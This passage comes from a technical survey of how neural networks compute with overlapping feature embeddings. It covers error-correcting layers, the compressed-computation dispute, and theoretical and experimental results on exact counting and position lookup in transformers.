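The results differ because the papers count different things. Hänni and colleagues count the neurons but not the readout vectors, one for each pair of features. In the example with 1,000 features, there are 499,500 readouts, and each reads from about 25 neurons. Reordering the outputs changes only which neurons each readout uses, so the readouts contain all the information that Adler and Shavit's argument measures. The neurons always compute the same function, and identifying the only function in a family takes no parameter bits.

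Adler and Shavit require the network itself to write the chosen outputs, in the specified order, into a d-dimensional vector that the next layer can use. If a later layer uses only some of the ANDs, its weights must specify which ones, and those weights count towards the size of the whole network.

### Errors over many layers

A computation with several steps has to keep errors from growing. If each layer doubled the error in its inputs, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.64 after six layers, enough to confuse 0 with 1. In the AND construction, errors can grow this way because each neuron adds up readouts of many features.

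Hänni and colleagues therefore require every readout to be close to 0 or 1, not just on the right side of a threshold. They argue that features without such a margin may not combine at all. Their example is two features, one active when the coordinate x₁ is positive and the other when x₂ is positive. This doesn't prove their claim, because four ReLU neurons can compute the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is positive exactly when both features are active. But when values can be arbitrarily close to the threshold, even a tiny later error can move them to the wrong side.

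A rounding function removes small errors:

round(x) = 3(ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

The rounding function returns 0 for anything below 1/3 and 1 for anything above 2/3, so 0.15 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1. Rounding each feature separately would take at least one neuron per feature, which superposition is meant to avoid. The error-correcting layer instead gives each feature a random code with values of +1 or −1 on about √(d/k) coordinates and 0 elsewhere. For each coordinate, the layer multiplies the readouts of the features that use it by their signs, adds them up, and rounds the sum to the nearest whole number from −2 to 2. If the errors in each sum stay below 1/3, the result is the exact sum of the active features' codes, except at coordinates where three or more of those codes overlap.

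This limits how many features the layer can correct. About n/√(kd) features use each coordinate. If their readouts have independent errors of size ε, the errors add up to about ε√(n/√(kd)). For a fixed k and errors of about 1/√d, the total stays small only if n is below a constant times d^1.5. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) likewise traces the exponent of 1.5 in this construction to the tolerance of its error correction.

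A network can imitate a logical circuit with n features at each of L steps by alternating AND layers with correcting layers. It needs 2L layers and a width of order n^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, and it works on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that the paper supports this result with only a proof sketch and draft material.

The hidden factors are large here too. In 4,096 dimensions, d^1.5 is 262,144. With four active features, the typical error of a readout is about 0.03. For 1,000 features, the errors on a coordinate add up to about 0.09, which rounding can remove. For 100,000 features, still fewer than d^1.5, they add up to about 0.87, and rounding fails.

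Adler and Shavit's construction thresholds each coordinate x in two steps, first computing y = ReLU(x − 1/4) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). Values up to 1/4 become exactly 0, and values of 3/4 or more become exactly 1. The construction keeps the noise small enough that thresholding removes all of it, so errors don't accumulate however many of these networks run in sequence.

### Signs of error correction in language models

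In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) reasoned that a network that removes interference but keeps features should react more strongly to a change along one feature's direction than to an equally large change spread over several. To test this, they rotated hidden vectors in an early layer and measured how much rotation it took to change a late layer by a set amount. Their candidate features came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

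An exponent summarizes how the model responds to mixtures of two directions. An exponent of 2 means only the overall size of a change matters, after allowing for how sensitive the model is to each direction. A higher exponent means mixtures have less effect. Across six language models, the exponent was about 2.3 for the contrasting prompts and about 2 for random directions and principal components. Directions from a sparse autoencoder gave a smaller exponent than the contrasting prompts, but still above 2.

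The difference is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an exponent of 2.3 means an even mixture needs a change only about 5 percent larger than a single direction does. The result fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that the models use a rounding layer or compute in superposition.

### The compressed-computation dispute

A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training can find them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a small network that seemed to learn such weights. It had 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1 but only 50 ReLU neurons, and it was trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A fixed random embedding mapped the inputs into 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, supplied the x, so the neurons only had to compute the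 100 ReLUs.

The obvious solution gives 50 of the features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. The trained network achieved a lower loss, with several neurons contributing to each feature. Braun and colleagues had built the model to test a method for splitting a network's weights into components. They suspected that the trained network's solution might depend less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it "compressed computation".

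Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The random embedding directions overlap slightly, so the connection delivers each input together with a little of the others. The neurons have to correct this mixture as well as compute the ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task is equivalent to training a plain layer of 50 neurons on the target

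ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the corrections for the overlaps.

They could then change the mixing matrix M directly. With M set to zero and sparse inputs, the trained network did no better than one that computes half the features exactly and ignores the rest. Ignoring half the features gives a loss of 0.0833 per feature, because ReLU(x)² averages 1/6 for each ignored feature. A network trained with M returned to the same loss as soon as they continued training it without M. When they used random matrices for M, the loss was lowest when the entries had a typical size of about 0.03, close to the typical overlap of random directions in 1,000 dimensions, 0.032.

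The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50 dimensions where M was strongest. But Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the trained solution. Weights they derived from M alone beat the simple baseline but did not match the trained network. The baseline of 0.0833 is exact only when M is zero. The strongest evidence is therefore that the advantage disappears when the mixing term is removed.

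### Training with a fourth-power loss

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) changed the task so that mixing could not help. The new network had no residual connection, and its target was exactly ReLU(x) for 100 features, with two active on average. When trained with the usual squared error, its 50 neurons still computed ReLU for only half of the features and ignored the rest. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers in this dispute.

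They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily. An error of e on each of two features gives a lower squared loss than an error of 1 on one feature and 0 on the other if e is below 0.71. With the fourth power, the loss is lower if e is below 0.84. The fourth power therefore favors computing every feature imperfectly more strongly than the squared error does.

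The network now computed all 100 features about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across features was 3 percent of its mean, compared with 99.9 percent under squared error. Every exponent tested between 2.5 and 8 gave similarly even errors.

In this solution, each feature had a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to the codes of 10 to 12 features. The input weights averaged 0.34 for neurons in a feature's code and −0.02 for the rest. A positive input activated the neurons in its feature's code, while a negative one left them at zero. The output weights were close to a scaled version of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the linear map that best undoes them.

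The researchers tested whether the codes carried the features' identities by placing one feature's activations on the neurons of another feature's code. The second feature then had the highest output in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from the list of codes and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in a code, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Ignoring half the features gave 28 times the trained loss, and adding a constant output for the ignored features lowered this only to 26 times.

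The exact codes mattered little as long as they had the same number of features per neuron and overlapped little with each other. Artificial codes with these properties gave 1.12 times the trained network's loss, while random codes of five neurons per feature gave 1.90 times. No artificial code matched the trained network, which also varied the individual weights in ways that the researchers only partly explained.

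This is good evidence that the small network shares neurons to compute its outputs, but its response to a single positive input has a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, because shrinking all the outputs reduces the interference on inactive features. The comparisons with the baselines use the fourth-power loss. With squared error, training still produced a network that ignores half the features. Language models train on neither loss, so we can't infer from this result which solution they would learn.

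The task is also easier than combining features, because each output depends on only one input and the network never has to detect that two particular features are active together. Shi and colleagues describe a closer test by Adler and colleagues (2025), who trained two-layer networks to compute ANDs of pairs of sparse inputs. The signs of the learned weights showed that inputs feeding the same output shared a group of neurons, as in Adler and Shavit's channels.

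## Exact counting and exact lookup with overlapping embeddings

Counting and lookup have answers that are either right or wrong. If "the" occurs seven times in a passage, 7.6 is wrong, and a model asked for the 500th word must not return a blend of several words. Overlapping embeddings cause errors in both tasks. In lookup, a network can shrink the error until rounding removes it. In counting, the simplest method adds a little error from each of the other tokens in the passage, and the total soon becomes too large for rounding to remove.

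### Counting by adding up embeddings

Suppose a passage has L tokens and token a occurs c times. An attention layer that weights every position equally returns the average of the token embeddings. Multiplying this average by L gives their sum, and the dot product of the sum with token a's unit embedding wₐ is

c + Σ_b c_b (wₐ · w_b)

where the sum runs over the other tokens b in the passage, each occurring c_b times. If all the embeddings are perpendicular, the result is exactly c. If they are random, the error typically has size √(Σ c_b²/d). Repetition makes it worse because every copy of a token adds the same overlap with the same sign, so the copies can't cancel.

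| Other tokens in the passage, d = 4,096 | Typical error | Rounding gives the wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| 100 different tokens, once each | 0.16 | 0.1% of the time |
| 1,000 different tokens, once each | 0.49 | 31% |
| One token, 32 times | 0.5 | 32% |
| One token, 1,000 times | 16 | 97% |

Arranging the embeddings more carefully doesn't help much. With 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that some pair overlaps by at least 0.0146, so 35 copies of one token in that pair shift the other's estimated count by more than one half.

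The right count may still be recoverable from the sum. In the last row, the sum combines only two different tokens, so although a single dot product can't recover both counts, a joint decoder like those described earlier could.

### When the vocabulary fits

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) calls this method the histogram solution and proves that one layer with one attention head and d neurons can count perfectly in passages of any length if the vocabulary size n is at most d. Each token gets its own axis, so coordinate i of the average is the fraction of the passage made up of token i.

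The neurons then have to select the right coordinate. The residual connection adds the embedding of the token in question, which raises that token's coordinate by 1. If neuron i computes ReLU(xᵢ − 1), it outputs the token's fraction when i is that token's coordinate and zero otherwise.

To turn the fraction into a count, the network also needs L. Writing a passage twice doubles every count but leaves the average unchanged, so a layer that only averages embeddings can't distinguish the doubled passage from the original. Yehudai and colleagues note that marking the last position is enough to fix this.

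They prove that when n ≥ 2d, every choice of embeddings makes the histogram solution fail on some inputs. They take the two tokens whose embeddings overlap most and consider a passage of d tokens, half of them one token and half the other. By the Welch bound, the overlap is at least 1/√(2d − 1), so the error is at least about 0.35√d, or about 23 for d = 4,096. In longer passages with the same even split, the error grows in proportion to the passage length L.

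### Attending only to copies of the same token

A second method, which Yehudai and colleagues call CountAttend, works even if n is much larger than d. It uses softmax to ignore the other tokens:

1. The last token in the passage, a, is the one to count. It scores every position by β times the dot product of wₐ with the embedding there. Copies of a score β, and other tokens score at most βμ, where μ is the coherence of the embeddings.
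2. After softmax, each copy of a has a weight of 1/(c + r), where the remainder r is at most L exp(−β(1 − μ)).
3. The last position carries a marker that no other position has. The output therefore contains the marker multiplied by about 1/c.
4. An MLP converts 1/c into c.

The remainder stays below one half if β is at least ln(2L)/(1 − μ). With 32,000 random embeddings in 4,096 dimensions, μ is about 0.094, so a β of 13.5 is enough for a passage of 100,000 tokens, compared with 12.2 for perpendicular embeddings. Overlap therefore requires scores about a tenth larger instead of adding an error for every token.

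The last step, recovering c from 1/c, is now the hard one, because 1/c and 1/(c + 1) get very close as c grows. At c = 1,000 they differ by about a millionth. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, some neighbouring counts above about 180 have the same reciprocal. Yehudai and colleagues invert the reciprocals using four ReLU neurons for every possible count, and prove that a two-layer ReLU network can't do this accurately enough unless its width grows in proportion to L.

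*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, a later paper by Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), avoids the inversion by adding a boundary token that receives B times as much attention as any other token. If c of the L tokens in a passage are spaces, the total weight on the spaces is c/(L + B). When B is much larger than L, this is almost exactly c/B, so multiplying by B gives the count without an MLP. The error is at most L²/(L + B), which is below one half for B = 2L². For L = 1,000, B is two million, and each additional space changes the total weight on the spaces by only about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

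Combining the two methods would give a layer whose width doesn't depend on L. Setting β = ln(4L)/(1 − μ) in the scores suppresses the other tokens enough to keep their error below 1/4, and a boundary token with B = 4L² adds an error of less than 1/4. The layer could count any token in a large vocabulary despite the overlaps, but it would need large weights and high precision instead of many neurons.

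### What the lower bounds limit

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a bound for networks with any number of layers. In a passage that repeats token b N times and ends with token a, the number of earlier tokens that match the last one is N if a and b are the same token, and 0 otherwise. If a and b have the two closest embeddings in the vocabulary, the network has to turn the small distance between them into a difference of N in the count, which requires large weights.

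They conclude that crowded embeddings force the weights to grow polynomially with the vocabulary, but their bound doesn't show this at realistic sizes. Under the bound, the two closest embeddings are at most 2R/(n^(1/d) − 1) apart, where n is the vocabulary size, d is the embedding dimension, and R is the length of the longest embedding. For 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, that is about 790R. Two vectors of length at most R are never more than 2R apart, so the formula gives a tighter limit only if n exceeds 2^d. The argument does show that the weights must grow with the length of the passage, but this would be true even for a vocabulary of two tokens.

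The bound for finding the count of the most frequent token doesn't depend on the size of the weights. It applies to a single attention layer with H heads of dimension d and p-bit numbers. In the proof, Alice and Bob each have a list of bits and want to know whether both lists have a 1 in the same place. Alice writes the first half of a passage. If her bit j is 1, she writes the token sⱼ, and otherwise she writes a filler token that appears nowhere else. Bob writes the second half in the same way, with different fillers. Some token then appears twice if and only if the lists both have a 1 in the same place.

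If the layer could find the highest count, Alice would only have to send Bob her half of the attention sums, which takes on the order of dHp bits. This problem is known to require as many bits as the lists are long, so

dHp ≥ c₀ min(n, L)

for some positive constant c₀. One head with 4,096 dimensions and 16-bit numbers already supplies 65,536 bits, so the bound starts to matter only when the vocabulary and the passage are both very large. It doesn't extend to deeper networks, because one layer passes vectors for all L positions to the next.

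### Counting experiments

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16, 32 or 64 dimensions on passages of 50 to 200 tokens, with vocabularies of 16 to 512. Errors rose steadily as the vocabulary grew, but more slowly in wider models. When the vocabulary was much larger than the number of dimensions, the models did no better than always guessing the average count. Adding layers and heads delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

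This pattern fits the idea that crowding makes counting harder, though a steady decline is weaker evidence for a threshold at n = d than a sudden drop would be. The error measure also exaggerates the trend, because it divides the absolute error by a token's expected count, which shrinks as the vocabulary grows.

Longer passages caused a more abrupt failure. Models trained on 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 32 made much larger errors as soon as the test passages exceeded 50 tokens. Overlap can't be the main reason, because longer passages alone were enough to make the models fail.

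Yehudai and colleagues then tested four language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on arrays of 5 to 30 numbers and asked for an immediate answer. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 got much worse as the arrays grew, while Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5 did much better. The arrays contained at most eight different numbers. Thousands of dimensions can easily fit eight perpendicular directions, so these failures are poor evidence that a large vocabulary is the obstacle.

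Shaffy and colleagues show that softmax makes counting costly even without crowding. Their passages contain only spaces and one kind of letter, and the network reads the count with a single dot product and rounds it. Linear attention, which doesn't divide by the total weight, can count exactly with weights that don't depend on L. Softmax attention needs longer vectors as L grows, at a rate that depends on layer normalization, a standard step that rescales vectors to a fixed length:

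| Normalization | Vector length needed to count up to L |
|---|---|
| None | proportional to L |
| After attention, fixed scale | proportional to L^1.5 |
| After attention, learned scale | proportional to L^0.75 |
| Before attention, fixed scale | no length is enough beyond an L of order e^√d |

If the network instead has a separate output vector for each possible count and picks the highest score, the vectors can stay short, but the margins shrink. After training, the smallest margin fell from about 10⁻³ at L = 100 to 10⁻⁶ at L = 1,000. Trained networks matched the predicted growth rates with no normalization and with a fixed scale after attention, but not with a learned scale.

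Language models may also work out a count and then fail to output it. In models with 0.4 to 8 billion parameters, *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) found linear readouts of the count with an R² above 0.99. The readout directions were almost perpendicular to the output vectors of the digits, with cosines of at most 0.032. Random directions would be about as close to perpendicular, so the cosines alone are weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from replacing the output vectors of nine digits, which raised accuracy on four tasks from at most 50 percent to between 61 and 100 percent when the models could choose only among the task's possible answers. Changing the vectors along a random direction had no effect.

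A high R² doesn't guarantee exact counts. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 9, an R² of 0.99 leaves a typical error of 0.26, and rounding gives the wrong count about 5 percent of the time. For counts from 1 to 100, the typical error at the same R² is 2.9.

### Looking up a position

Lookup works much better than counting when vectors overlap. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the index lookup task, in which a model reads L symbols followed by a number and has to output the symbol at that position. Attention can do this if every position has a code that serves as its key, and the number produces the code of the position it refers to as a query. Perpendicular codes would take L dimensions.

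Bhattamishra and colleagues use nearly perpendicular sign vectors as position codes, so L positions need only on the order of log L dimensions. By the union bound derived earlier, 737 dimensions are enough to give 100,000 positions codes that overlap by at most 1/4.

Softmax always gives some weight to the wrong positions, so the question is how much. Let γ be the largest overlap, and suppose the dot product of the query with the right key is at least 1 − γ. This allows for codes whose length is only approximately 1. If the layer multiplies every dot product by β, the right position scores at least β(1 − γ) and each wrong one at most βγ. The total weight on the wrong positions is then at most

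L exp(βγ)/exp(β(1 − γ)) = L exp(−β(1 − 2γ))

To keep this below an error δ, it is enough that

β ≥ ln(L/δ)/(1 − 2γ)

For L = 100,000, γ = 0.25 and δ = 0.001, β has to be about 37. A hundred times as many positions would raise it only to 46. The sign codes have length exactly 1, so the right score exceeds the best wrong one by at least 1 − γ, and a β of 25 is enough.

Attention heads often have 128 dimensions, far fewer than 737. At that size, the largest overlap among 100,000 random codes would be about 0.56, by a normal approximation. A β of about 42 would still keep the error below 0.001.

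If the symbols have binary codes, rounding can make the answer exact. When the wrong positions have a total weight below 1/4, each bit comes out as a number below 1/4 or above 3/4, and the rounding function described earlier turns it back into exactly 0 or 1. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of such constructions, shows that β = ln(8L)/gap is enough. For a gap of 1/2 and 100,000 positions, this is about 27.

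They also compare other position codes, some of which need very few dimensions:

| Position code | Dimensions for 100,000 positions | Gap between the right score and the best wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One axis per position | 100,000 | 1 |
| Nearly perpendicular sign vectors | 737 | at least 0.75 |
| Position and its square | 2 | 1, but scores reach 10¹⁰ |
| Layer-norm hash | 4 | about 2/p⁴ at position p |

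The third code gives position j the key (2j, −j²) and uses the query (p, 1) to look up position p. The score is 2pj − j² = p² − (p − j)², which is highest at j = p and lower by 1 at the neighbouring positions. At p = 100,000 the highest score is 10¹⁰, and 32-bit floats near that value are 1,024 apart, so they can't represent a gap of 1. The layer-norm hash effectively encodes each position as an angle, and the angles get closer together as p grows. Near position 100 the score gap is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is too small for 32-bit floats to represent in scores of that size. Nearly perpendicular codes use more dimensions but keep a large gap.

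Recurrent models, which process a text one symbol at a time, have no such shortcut because the position that matters is given only at the end. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that these models need at least one bit of memory per symbol if each symbol can be 0 or 1. At 16 bits per number, a text of 100,000 symbols requires at least 6,250 numbers. The same limit applies to linear attention, whose memory also has a fixed size. In their experiments, one-layer transformers learned the task almost perfectly within a few thousand steps, while recurrent models still had low accuracy after 25 times as many. The texts were too short for the memory limit to explain this difference, which came from how easily the models learned.

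### Averaging over chosen positions

Some tasks need information from several positions at once. One example is sparse averaging, from *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023). Each position holds a vector and a list of k positions, and must output the average of the vectors at the listed positions.

If the query is the sum of the k position codes, the listed positions get slightly different scores. With k = 10 and random codes in 4,096 dimensions, the scores typically deviate from 1 by 0.047. The exponential in softmax magnifies these differences. At β = 20, a deviation of 0.047 changes a position's weight by a factor of about 2.6, so the result is far from an even average.

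Sanford and colleagues use methods from compressed sensing to find a query that gives all k listed positions the same score and every other position a lower one. This takes on the order of k log L dimensions, plus the dimension of the vectors being averaged. With unlimited precision, they can remove the log L factor by placing the codes on a polynomial curve, like the one that retrieves any group of k documents in 2k + 1 dimensions.

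They also prove that the number of dimensions times the number of bits per coordinate must be at least of order k if the error is to stay below 1/(2k). The proof uses Alice and Bob again. Alice's k bits determine which positions are on the list, and Bob's bits determine the values there. Bob can tell from the average whether they share a 1, and Alice only has to send him the query vector, so that vector must carry on the order of k bits. The allowed error shrinks as k grows because changing one value from −1 to 1 moves the average by only 2/k.

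Training can find such solutions. Sanford and colleagues trained an attention unit on 20 positions with k = 3, and it learned nearly the same attention pattern as their construction. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) later proved that a transformer with randomized position codes can learn the task by gradient descent.

### When rounding restores the exact answer

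Rounding gives the exact answer if the possible answers are discrete and the error is always less than half the distance between them. A lookup can meet this condition because raising β shrinks the error exponentially. The histogram method can't, because its possible answers stay 1 apart while its error grows as the passage gets longer. Multiplying the readout by a larger number doesn't help, because it enlarges the error and the distance between answers by the same factor.

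Ties cause a different problem. If the old and new door codes from the earlier example match the query equally well, softmax returns the average of the two values. Wherever their binary codes differ, the result is 1/2, which rounding can't resolve. Yang and colleagues break ties by adding a small term such as −1/j to the score at position j, which favours later positions. The term has to be smaller than the gap between scores that aren't tied. At positions 1,000 and 1,001, the terms differ by only about a millionth, so softmax would need a β in the millions to choose clearly between the two positions.

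Low precision can help or hurt the lookup, depending on the gap between the right score and the others. In the example with β = 37, each wrong position has a weight of at most about 10⁻⁸. The 16-bit half-precision format rounds this to zero, which leaves all the weight on the right position. If the gap is smaller than the rounding error, as in the layer-norm hash, the right score and its neighbours round to the same value and the lookup fails.

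Yang and colleagues show that attention and MLP layers multiply a small input error by at most a constant. The error can still build up over many layers unless the network rounds between steps, as in the Boolean circuits described earlier. Wei, Chen and Ma (2023), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, prove a related result for networks whose hidden values on the training data come from a finite set, such as 0 and 1. Adding layers in proportion to the original depth makes such a network much less sensitive to small changes on those data.

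Writing out intermediate steps is another way of rounding, because each token a model writes is a discrete choice that discards small errors in the scores. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) notes that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many times it can update a running count internally, and argues that writing the count step by step allows perfect counting under ideal assumptions. The model still has to write the right token each time. When Yehudai and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B go through an array of 20 numbers one by one, it inserted a 2 that wasn't there and counted seven 2s instead of six.
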